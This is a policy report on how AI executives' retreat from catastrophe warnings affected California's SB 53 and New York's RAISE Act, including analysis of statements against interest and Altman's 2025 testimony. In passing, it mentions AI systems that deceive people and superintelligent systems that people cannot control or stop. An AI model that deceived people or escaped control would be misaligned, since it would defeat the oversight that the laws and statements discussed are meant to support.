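# How AI company leaders' 2025 turn from catastrophic-risk warnings affected state AI bills in California and New York

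## The warnings, the companies and the two state bills

In 2025 California and New York became the first US states to enact laws written for the most capable AI models. California passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), and New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). Both grew out of a debate that began in 2023, when the heads of the companies building these models warned that the technology might cause a catastrophe and asked the government to regulate them. Supporters of state bills quoted these warnings. By 2025 several of the same companies were talking more about competition with China and asking the federal government to override state AI laws. The usual account is that the two bills' sponsors could no longer rely on company leaders to make the case for regulation persuasive, so they dropped the warnings and argued for transparency and whistleblower protections instead.

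Both laws deal with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The legal definition depends mainly on whether a developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train the model. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An incident can meet this definition and still fall far short of the human extinction that company leaders talked about in 2023.

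### The developers and their warnings

Fortune (2024) named OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta when describing the fear that regulation would favour a select few developers. OpenAI, whose chief executive is Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is led by Demis Hassabis and makes the Gemini models. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, makes Claude, and its chief executive is Dario Amodei. Meta owns Facebook and releases models that anyone can download and modify. Microsoft develops AI itself and has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. Trade associations such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress lobby for the wider industry, and their positions do not always match those their member companies state themselves.

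On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee. When asked for specific reforms, he first proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. He also proposed safety tests before release and independent audits. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

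Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It reads, in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it. The nonprofit noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that Meta's leaders did not.

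The Statement proposes no law. Altman wanted a federal agency, followed by international standards, and told the senators that licensing was meant for future systems, not the models of the day. His written evidence was milder than his spoken answer. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" above some threshold of capability. He also wrote of making sure that the United States "stays in the lead on AI", so national competition was already a small part of the message in 2023. In 2025, critics noticed the China-competition framing, which presents AI policy chiefly as a contest with China that the United States could lose through regulation.

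The warnings were very useful to anyone drafting a bill. The argument from developers' own warnings supports a bill by citing what AI companies or their leaders have said about the dangers of AI. It relies on the idea of a statement against interest. People more readily believe a statement that harms the speaker's own interests, and a company that calls its product dangerous seems to be making one.

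### How the states legislate, and what can stop them

Congress heard the warnings but did little, which left regulation to the states. O'Brien (2023) reported in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* that there was no immediate sign of sweeping federal rules on the day of the hearing. By July 2024, according to Fortune, Congress had mostly given up on acting before that year's elections.

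In California, the legislator who introduces a bill and steers it through committees in both houses is called its author, and "sponsor" means an outside group that promotes it. New York calls the legislator the sponsor, and this report does the same for both states. Before a committee hearing in California, the committee's staff publish an analysis that sets out existing law, the bill's proposed changes, the sponsor's statement of why the bill is needed, and the arguments for and against it. These analyses are a good record of the case legislators had in front of them, but a poorer guide to the sponsor's own reasoning, because staff write most of the text and choose most of the quotations.

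Once both houses have passed a bill, the governor can sign or veto it. Two thirds of each house can override a veto. They have 60 calendar days to do so, not counting joint recesses (California State Assembly, 2024). Overrides are very rare. A legislator whose bill is vetoed normally introduces another bill.

New York differs in two ways that matter for the RAISE Act. First, a legislator there files a sponsor memo with the bill that includes a justification, so the sponsor's reasons are on record in the sponsor's own name. Second, the governor can bargain after the legislature has voted, and may agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature later changes it through a follow-up law called a chapter amendment. The text that the governor signed may therefore not be the final version of the law.

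Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, which lawyers call federal preemption. This requires an act of Congress, which can either override state laws directly or give an agency the power to issue binding rules that do so. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, because an order only instructs the federal government's own agencies. It can send federal lawyers to court against a state, but they must still show the judge that the state law conflicts with a federal statute or a constitutional provision. President Trump signed an order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* describes the order as a threat to SB 53, but it did not repeal that law. The greater threat to state AI laws was the moratorium, a 2025 proposal in Congress to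 bar states from enforcing them for a period of years.

### SB 1047, the bill that failed

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, made California's first attempt in 2024 with SB 1047. The April version required a developer about to train a model above the 10^26 threshold to decide whether it could reasonably rule out certain "hazardous capabilities". These included helping someone cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and doing at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer that could not rule these out had to protect the model against theft, write and follow a safety protocol, and be able to shut the model down. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The state attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing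 the model, excluding labour, and up to 30 percent for a later violation.

Wiener amended the bill repeatedly. He added a floor of $100 million in training costs to reassure startups, saying in Transformer's *Wiener* that he wanted the bill to be "light touch", and in August 2024 he dropped a proposed state regulator. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) that developers would still have had to submit safety plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A transparency requirement is a duty to publish safety plans and test results or to report incidents. SB 1047 went well beyond that, because developers would also have had to meet a standard of safety.

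No known model had yet reached the threshold, and Wiener accepted that existing models did not have the hazardous capabilities. Supporters had no disaster to point to, so their case had to rest on forecasts, and the developers knew more than anyone about what they were building.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing that April, reprinted the Statement on AI Risk, named Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as signatories, and quoted Altman's testimony that safety requirements for AI companies were "vital". It also listed promises that seven companies had made at the White House in July 2023, including security testing before release, and observed that "the very companies that would be regulated by this bill" had committed themselves to similar safeguards. The Chamber of Progress, an industry lobby group, had written that the bill was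 about nightmare scenarios with "no basis in reality". The staff replied that this directly contrasted with the "very clear public proclamations from industry leaders" and leading academics.

Two months later, Assembly staff began the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) with an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies wrote that the companies "themselves have acknowledged these risks". The staff later repeated the Senate committee's passage about the Statement. The Center for AI Safety's political arm, one of the three groups co-sponsoring the bill, also cited the Statement.

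Wiener's own statement of purpose, which appears in both analyses, quotes no executive. When he used the companies' words against them, he cited their promises more than their warnings. He told KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, that the bill only required the testing that laboratories had "repeatedly and publicly committed to perform". After the Assembly vote, his office quoted him in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* as saying that SB 1047 "codifies commitments" the largest companies had already made. This argument depended less on whether chief executives kept warning about AI, because a company could stop talking about extinction and still be on record as having promised to test its models.

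The companies mostly fought the bill. That August, in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) listed Google and Meta as public opponents and Microsoft as officially neutral but in favour of a national law. OpenAI told Wiener that serious AI risks were a national security matter for the federal government to regulate. Anthropic first offered support only if Wiener amended the bill, chiefly by replacing enforcement before any harm with liability after a catastrophe. After he made changes, it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its harms, as Fortune (2024) reported. Investors at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and some prominent California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, campaigned against the bill. Some critics warned that the bill would cause America to lose its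 lead in AI to China.

Lovely accused the industry of hypocrisy for wanting regulation "until someone tries to regulate them". The charge is only partly fair. Altman had asked for a federal licensing agency, and a company can want that and still object to fifty sets of state rules. Wiener also said he would prefer one strong federal law. But Congress was not about to pass one, so in the summer of 2024 leaving regulation to Washington meant, in practice, no binding rules. The episode also makes it harder to date the companies' turn to 2025. In 2024 there was already a wide gap between what they had said about danger and what they would accept in a statute, and they were already citing China in their arguments.

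The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. He then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a panel of experts whose final report came out in June 2025.

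### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, into law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes it as "much narrower than its predecessor" and as an attempt to carry out the Working Group's recommendations. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model, and may do so in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks at release. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also contains a whistleblower protection, which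 bars developers from punishing employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents if they report dangers or violations. It does not set a minimum level of safety for models. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it.

Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both New York City Democrats, sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores introduced it in the Assembly on 5 March 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. The text that the legislature passed, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), applies to companies that have spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It requires them to publish a safety and security protocol and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It goes further than SB 53 by forbidding developers to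 release a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning 100 or more deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. The maximum penalty is $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million. This text contains no whistleblower protection, which is hard to reconcile with the usual account of what the sponsors were promoting. Hochul signed the bill with a chapter amendment to follow, and the final act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk.

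That account makes three claims that could be true or false separately. The first is that AI company leaders retreated from their warnings in 2025, rather than adding a new message to the old one. The second is that this retreat weakened an argument based on what they had said in 2023. The third is that it changed what Wiener, Bores and Gounardes said when seeking support for their bills.

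## What a developer's warning proves, and what a later change of tone takes away

Supporters of a bill can quote a chief executive's warning to offer evidence that the danger is real, to accuse a company that opposes the bill of inconsistency, or to give political cover to colleagues who worry about looking hostile to business. If the company stops warning about AI, some of these uses weaken much more than others.

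### The argument and its uses

As evidence of danger, the argument from developers' own warnings runs like this:

1. The leaders of companies that build frontier models have said that such models could cause a catastrophe.
2. They know the technology better than legislators do, and saying this harms their own companies, so they probably believe it and have good grounds for it.
3. The risk of catastrophe is therefore probably serious.
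4. A state should require precautions against a serious risk of catastrophe if they are worth their cost.
5. This bill requires precautions that are worth their cost.
6. The legislature should therefore pass the bill.

The warnings don't support any line after line 3. A legislator can accept all of the Statement on AI Risk and still vote against a bill that seems badly designed, and Newsom took a position close to this when he vetoed SB 1047. Legislators can also reach line 3 without executives' warnings, for example by listening to academic researchers or reading safety test results.

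If a company has called its technology dangerous and asked for regulation, and then fights a bill that would regulate it, legislators have a reason to distrust either the old warning or the new objections. Lovely's 2024 accusation of hypocrisy was a charge of this kind. Such charges are about the company and don't show how dangerous AI is.

Political cover protects legislators from blame. A legislator who votes to regulate a rich local industry may later be blamed for lost jobs and investment, and can reply that even the industry asks for regulation. It hardly matters whether the executive making the request is right, or even sincere, but the request has to be prominent and the industry has to still be making it.

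### Why people believe statements against interest

Courts usually exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. US federal courts make an exception for a statement against interest if the speaker cannot testify. Rule 804 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires that, when the speaker made the statement, it threatened their money or property or exposed them to liability so clearly that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The committee that proposed the rule assumed that people do not make damaging statements about themselves "unless satisfied for good reason that they are true".

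In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court read this exception narrowly. Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car that Reginald Harris was driving. Harris admitted to transporting the drugs and said they belonged to Fredel Williamson. The Court held that Harris's admission of his own guilt did not make his claims about Williamson more credible, since a small offender who names a bigger one may hope for a lighter sentence. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote, "One of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth." Four justices went further and thought Harris's admissions were so closely tied to his attempts to shift the blame that no part of the confession deserved special trust.

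Altman's Senate testimony was also mixed. His warning of harm seems to go against the interests of a company that sells AI, but his proposal for a licensing agency and his talk of American leadership do not obviously go against OpenAI's. Under O'Connor's approach, legislators should give extra weight only to the warning and judge the licensing proposal on its merits. Under the stricter approach, they would first ask whether he gave the warning to win support for the proposal.

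The legal test concerns what the speaker believed, and a sincere speaker can still be wrong. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes a psychology experiment on this distinction, which Wood ran with Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken. Participants read about a small town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial ruin, or make gradual changes and risk ruining the river. The researchers worded the description so that participants started out neutral. They then read a campaign speech in favour of protecting the river by a lawyer who was running for mayor. The researchers varied whether the lawyer had a background with industrial or environmental interests, and whether the audience was company workers or a group of environmentalists and tourism businesses.

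The same position was more persuasive when it went against what participants expected from the candidate's past or audience, because an expected position made them suspect bias. When a candidate with an environmental past defended the river, participants thought the candidate was sincere but had a one-sided view of the facts, which Wood calls a knowledge bias. When a candidate defended the river to environmentalists, participants suspected the candidate of saying what the audience wanted to hear, which is a reporting bias.

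If an AI executive's warning of catastrophe is bad for business, the executive has a good answer to suspicions of reporting bias. Suspicions of knowledge bias are harder to answer, because people who found companies to build superhuman AI tend to have already believed that AI would be extraordinarily powerful, for good or ill. Their warnings can be honest and still owe more to that belief than to anything they have seen in their laboratories.

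Wood lists several earlier experiments with broadly the same pattern, and some that failed to find the expected effect. In one from 1966, mentioned in Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, a criminal was persuasive when arguing for stronger law enforcement. Wood also draws on an older theory that listeners tend to reject any position very far from their own, whoever argues for it. If the theory is right, a legislator who finds the idea of human extinction absurd may not be persuaded by hearing it from Altman.

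Economists use the term "cheap talk" for a message that carries no penalty for the sender, commits the sender to nothing and cannot be checked. Cheap talk can carry information if the sender and the listener want roughly the same outcome. If the sender would gain from being believed whether or not the message is true, the listener should ignore it. Signing a one-sentence statement comes close to cheap talk, since it committed nobody to anything. Asking the Senate for a licensing agency was potentially riskier, but only to the extent that Altman thought Congress might create one. Delaying a profitable model because of its dangers would be better evidence than either, because a company that did not believe in the dangers would have little reason to accept the loss.

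### An illustrative calculation

In all three fields, a warning's value as evidence depends on how much more likely the speaker was to give it if it was true than if it was false. The figures here illustrate that comparison and are not estimates of the actual risk.

Suppose a legislator starts with a probability of 0.30 that the risk is serious. The odds are then 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43. Suppose also that executives are three times as likely to warn the public if the risk is serious as if it is not. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, a warning multiplies the odds by three, to about 1.29, or a probability of 0.56.

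Two years later the executives stop talking about catastrophe. By then they have investors to reassure and regulation to avoid, so they would probably have gone quiet whether or not the risk was serious, and their silence is weak evidence that the danger has gone away. If the chance of silence is 0.7 when the risk is serious and 0.8 when it is not, the legislator multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.8, or 0.875, and the probability that the risk is serious falls only from 0.56 to 0.53. To cancel the warning completely, silence would have to be three times as likely when the risk is not serious as when it is.

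The original warning is much weaker evidence if it was self-serving. Suppose the executives had so much to gain from it that they were only 1.2 times likelier to give it if the risk was serious. The warning then raises the probability from 0.30 to just 0.34, and the later silence lowers it to 0.31. So a change of tone lowers the estimate mostly by persuading people that the warning was always weak evidence. A legislator who had reached 0.56, and who decides after the companies' turn that the right ratio was 1.2 all along, should fall to 0.31, rather than to the 0.53 that the silence alone would justify.

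An open retraction would differ from silence because an executive could give reasons for it, such as new test results, that other people could check. Without such reasons, a retraction deserves less trust than the warning did, because a company would like legislators to believe that its product is safer than it had said and doesn't need regulation.

It is also easy to overcount warnings in this calculation. Three independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of three, would multiply the odds by 27 and raise the probability to 0.92. But Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the same sentence, work in the same small field and have read many of the same arguments, so their three signatures are stronger evidence than one but much weaker than three independent warnings.

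Real people do not revise their beliefs this neatly. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, found that people at first discounted material from sources they distrusted. Over time, they tended to stop connecting the material with its source and came to accept some of it. This suggests that a legislator could lose faith in an executive and still remember the danger the executive described. That is less likely during a fight over a bill, when opponents have good reason to keep reminding people where the warning came from.

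### The marketing objection

Many critics think the low ratio is right because the 2023 warnings served the companies' interests from the start. Some see the warnings as advertising, because a product that might end civilisation must be very powerful, which appeals to investors and customers. Others see them as a bid for rules that would favour incumbents. A licensing agency might have protected OpenAI's position, since OpenAI could pay for licence applications, audits and lawyers far more easily than a new rival could.

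Another version is that the warnings were a distraction. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with the tobacco companies, whose executives agreed in 1953 to respond to evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead drew attention to speculative future dangers, which made documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. He notes that in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the extinction statement, praised the American companies' voluntary rules moments later, and within months was pushing to weaken much of the Act. He adds that executives who signed a March 2023 open letter calling for a moratorium on new models did not observe one themselves.

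This evidence is mostly about timing, which is weak evidence of motive. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives agreed on the strategy at a secret meeting, and thinks they more likely noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it. The failure to pause is weak evidence too, because an executive who sincerely feared the technology might still refuse to stop while competitors carried on. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had not signed the March letter in any case.

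Defenders of the warnings reply that if talk of extinction were good for business, more companies would have joined in. Meta's leaders did not sign the statement. Microsoft's chief technology officer did, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was not at all worried about the arrival of human-level AI. Some of the warnings also predate the products. In a February 2015 blog post, months before OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had no chatbot to sell and no AI bill to oppose at the time, but he still had some interest in giving the warning, because he was about to raise money and recruit researchers for a laboratory that presented itself as the safe way to build such a machine.

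The fight over SB 1047 proves less than people on both sides suggest. OpenAI's opposition does not refute the idea that it wanted rules to protect incumbents, because the bill put its burdens on the biggest developers and spared startups. The opposition also does not prove that the warnings were insincere, because Altman had asked only for federal rules. The episode does show that the warnings hurt the industry's lobbying, since legislative staff in Sacramento used the executives' words to rebut its lobbyists. But under Rule 804 a statement has to be against the speaker's interest when the speaker makes it, and it is not clear that anyone at OpenAI in May 2023 expected a state senator to turn the testimony into a bill.

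The objection is stronger against the requests for particular rules than against the underlying belief in danger, which some of these people held before they had much to sell. A fair-minded legislator might choose a different ratio for each speaker, somewhere between 1.2 and 3.

### Old words and present support

The objection that a company's warnings were marketing does little to weaken the charge of inconsistency. According to the committee's note on Rule 804, a statement offered in court against the party who made it does not have to have been against that party's interest. It is enough that the party said it. Similarly, a senator who confronts a company with its 2023 testimony does not have to show that the testimony was sincere, and if it was only marketing, the company looks worse.

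A change of tone often strengthens the charge of inconsistency, since it widens the gap between what the company said then and what it says now. The company can still defend itself by explaining what changed its mind, or by pointing out that it only ever asked for federal rules. The charge also loses force as the quoted warning ages and the executives and models change. It only works against companies that gave warnings, so it is no use against Meta or the Chamber of Progress.

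When company leaders retreat from their warnings, the warnings' value as political cover suffers most. A legislator cannot comfortably say that the industry wants regulation while its lobbyists are asking for less of it, and opponents can answer a quotation from 2023 with a letter from this week. Support from a single large company can repair some of the damage. When Anthropic backed SB 53, supporters could say that a leading developer thought the bill workable. That is a weaker claim than saying the industry is asking for regulation, but it may be enough for a nervous legislator.

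It is hard to know how many members need such reassurance. The researcher Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center about an experiment in which he briefed about 75 legislators in a Southern state on real bills, randomly assigning who received which information. The results suggested that lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues and change position when those colleagues do. Zelizer tested briefings, not company endorsements, but if endorsements spread in a similar way, a retreat by the companies would matter mainly because it influenced the few members whom others trust on technology.

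### What experiments on legislators add

*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* describes a field experiment that tested messages about AI on state legislators. The political scientists Daniel S. Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices across the United States. Some emails contained a story, some contained expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The researchers also varied the framing, presenting AI as a matter of technological competition in some emails and stressing its ethical implications in others. They recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on links to further material, or registered for or attended a webinar.

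Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent relative to the control group, and stories raised it by 34 percent. If 100 out of 1,000 control offices had responded, the equivalent figures would have been 128 and 134. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of message worked equally well. Offices in more professional legislatures, and in states with less experience of AI policy, responded more to both. Schiff and Schiff's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* gives examples of the stories, including one about growing competition between the United States and China and one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

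The most relevant finding for SB 53 and the RAISE Act is that the competition and ethics framings did equally well. The experiment therefore gave no evidence that the China-competition framing, which companies later adopted, interested state legislators more. But it measured interest, not agreement. A legislator may click on a link about China to argue with it, and the click may have come from a member of staff. The think tank also sent its emails in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT and well before the extinction statement. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) describes early AI policymaking as seemingly bipartisan and examines how it became polarised, so the same emails might get a different reception now. The experiment also did not compare a warning from an AI company with the same warning from someone else, so it cannot test the argument from developers'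 own warnings.

Research on other subjects gives further reasons for caution. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* reports on five randomised trials about substance use, but the researchers had chosen politicians they identified as champions of the issue. *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails* (2022) describes a study of 6,509 state legislators in which local economic figures made Democrats, but not Republicans, more likely to open messages about childhood adversity. *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (2021) found that stories meant to build support for early childcare policies could reduce it among state legislators.

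## What company leaders said in public in 2025

Most of the leaders who had warned of catastrophe in 2023 were still doing so in 2025. The clearest change was in what Altman asked for. In 2023 he wanted a federal agency to license powerful models, but in May 2025 he told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. He said much less about danger that spring, although he and OpenAI returned to the subject later that year.

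### Altman before the Senate Commerce Committee

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race". The committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, opened by saying that America had to beat China. The other witnesses were Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the heads of AMD, which designs chips, and CoreWeave, which runs data centres for AI companies.

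In his written testimony, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) told the committee that OpenAI was confident of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) during President Trump's time in office. He loosely defined AGI as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. He wrote that AGI would create "new risk areas" but did not say what they were, and he expected the good to outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude". He wanted infrastructure (chips, data centres and energy) and asked for no safety rules. He did not name China, but he wrote that an American-led version of AI had to prevail over "an authoritarian one".

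AI safety was Sam Altman's main subject in 2023, but it took up only one short paragraph of his 2025 written statement, which said that AGI must be safe to reach its full potential. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, noted that Altman had mentioned safety dozens of times in 2023, but slightly overstated the change by describing an absence of such references in 2025.

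In the best-known exchange, Cruz likened SB 1047 to a California motor vehicle department for AI models and asked how harmful it would be to create a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous," according to the transcript from Tech Policy Press. Cruz had asked only about approval by the government, but Tech Policy Press's introduction to the transcript describes Altman as rejecting proposals that developers vet their own systems before release. Altman told another senator at the same hearing that outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process.

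SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act did not require developers to get the government's permission before releasing a model. In his answer, Altman was objecting to his own 2023 idea of an agency that licenses models, which is a form of prior approval. His objection did not apply to anything Wiener, Bores or Gounardes had proposed, even though Cruz had used Wiener's bill to introduce the question.

Altman gave two reasons for being wary of regulation. He said that as he had "learned more about how the world works", he had become more afraid that policy could go too far. He also pointed to Europe, where a new model had to go through such a long process that OpenAI staff joked about launching features that were "not available in the EU". Both reasons concern the harm regulation can do, not how dangerous AI is, so a legislator could accept everything he said about prior approval and still believe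 his 2023 warnings.

When Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether self-regulation was sufficient, Altman said no, and that "some policy is good". He explained that people want to trust a product without testing it themselves, as they do when they board an aeroplane. The comparison was awkward because a government agency must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers. Altman also agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on how risky an application is. Asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology needed to set standards, the other three witnesses said yes, but Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

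He was firmer about the states, saying it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation" and that he wanted a single federal framework with a light touch. At the end, Cruz asked each witness about a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state regulation of AI, or some other form of federal preemption. Altman said he was not sure what a learning period meant, but that one light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me". Smith also wanted the federal government to lead, and had earlier warned against approval requirements "at state levels".

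Altman said that the United States was ahead of China by "not a huge amount of time" and needed "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". He said DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose model and app had caused alarm in America that winter, was "not a huge deal". CoreWeave's chief executive called the DeepSeek episode a starting gun for the wider public. Most of the talk of a race came from the senators, who had organised the hearing around it and asked about it repeatedly, so the hearing is a poor test of what Altman would have said unprompted. The chairman also asked him how much harm rules would do, whereas a senator in 2023 had asked him which rules he wanted.

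Altman came closest to a warning when Senator John Fetterman asked about the singularity, the idea that AI will begin to improve itself and change the world faster than people can foresee. Altman said such tools would do things "that we can't quite wrap our heads around" and called for "humility and some caution", though he also said that humans have "a wonderful ability to adapt". Smith was more specific in an answer about exporting chips, where he listed creating a pandemic, a biological weapon or a nuclear weapon among the uses of AI that a country should want to prevent, but nobody asked him or Altman to say more.

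### The Paris summit

Three months earlier, world leaders and AI executives had met in Paris for the third in a series of international summits. At the first, Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, 28 countries including the United States and China signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. US Vice President J. D. Vance announced there that he had come to discuss opportunity, not safety, according to *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025).

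Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive and Hassabis's boss, took a similar position at the Paris summit, where he said that "The biggest risk could be missing out." The remark appears in a list of company leaders' statements about extreme risks that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a report that grades AI companies on safety. Pichai also said in Paris that successful policy addresses risks "without stymying innovation". His emphasis was different in 2020, when he wrote in an article on why AI needed regulation that good rules would consider safety, explainability, fairness and accountability.

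Amodei disagreed, calling the summit a "missed opportunity" and saying that several topics needed more focus and urgency because the technology was moving so fast. Business Insider quoted him that February as saying that Anthropic worried mostly about misuse and AI autonomy, which could be "threats to the lives of millions of people".

Whether the Paris statements show that the industry had moved on from safety depends on who counts as a leader. Vance's and Pichai's remarks alone give that impression, but Pichai had never been one of the industry's prominent voices on extinction. Amodei, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, used the summit to complain that governments were not attentive enough.

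### Altman's essay and what followed

On 10 June, a month after the Senate hearing, Altman (2025) published *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay that was bolder about the technology and more relaxed about its effects. He wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return, and "takeoff" is the field's word for a period of very rapid AI improvement. He thought humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, and that so far this was "much less weird than it seems like it should be".

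The Future of Life Institute highlighted passages in which Altman predicted that living through the singularity would feel "impressive but manageable", partly because society is resilient and adapts quickly. The institute compared this with his 2023 comment that the worst case was "lights out for all of us" and concluded that he appears to have tempered his warnings. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the AI blogger thezvi thanked Altman for sharing his thoughts but accused him of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when "the default is for everything to be not fine". *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) reported a heated debate on social media among other readers about whether AI had really begun to improve itself.

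The point about adapting expands on what Altman had told Fetterman in May. Unlike his complaints about the cost of regulation, it is a reason to worry less about AI itself. Others can examine it, but it is a general belief about society, not a finding about the models. It also addresses only some of the old fears, because a resilient society may cope with rapid changes in work or education, but it is much less clear how resilience would help against a system people could not control, one of the dangers behind the 2023 statement.

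Altman's tone changed again within weeks, and in July he publicly warned about biological threats from AI. This danger was smaller than extinction but closer to what the state bills covered, because an attack with an AI-designed pathogen could easily pass SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk.

In November OpenAI published recommendations saying that it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic". It suggested that research could help the world decide whether "the whole field should slow development" as AI came closer to being able to improve itself. It also said that nobody should deploy superintelligence without being able to align and control it, which means ensuring that it does what people intend and being able to stop it if it does not. This was a strong warning, and it went further than Altman's 2023 Senate testimony by raising the possibility of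 a general slowdown. But it came from the company rather than from Altman himself, it concerned systems that did not exist yet, and the passage that the Future of Life Institute quotes proposes no law.

### The other leaders

Hassabis's public statements about risk changed little. In a 2025 interview with TIME, he compared AI to nuclear energy, which can do good but "could also be terribly destructive". He also said that year that AGI was only a handful of years away. He called AI systems that deceive people "incredibly dangerous" and encouraged government security institutes to investigate deception. Shane Legg, his co-founder at Google DeepMind, told Axios that AI "can and should be regulated". The Future of Life Institute notes that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews, while Google's leaders do not.

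Amodei kept up his warnings after the Paris summit. He repeatedly said that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist by 2026 or 2027. In May he told interviewers that AI might eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Unemployment on that scale would be a disaster for many people, but it would not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. In October he published a statement on Anthropic's commitment to American leadership in AI, in which he still wrote of "speaking honestly about risks and benefits". He evidently thought he could support American leadership in AI while warning that the technology was dangerous.

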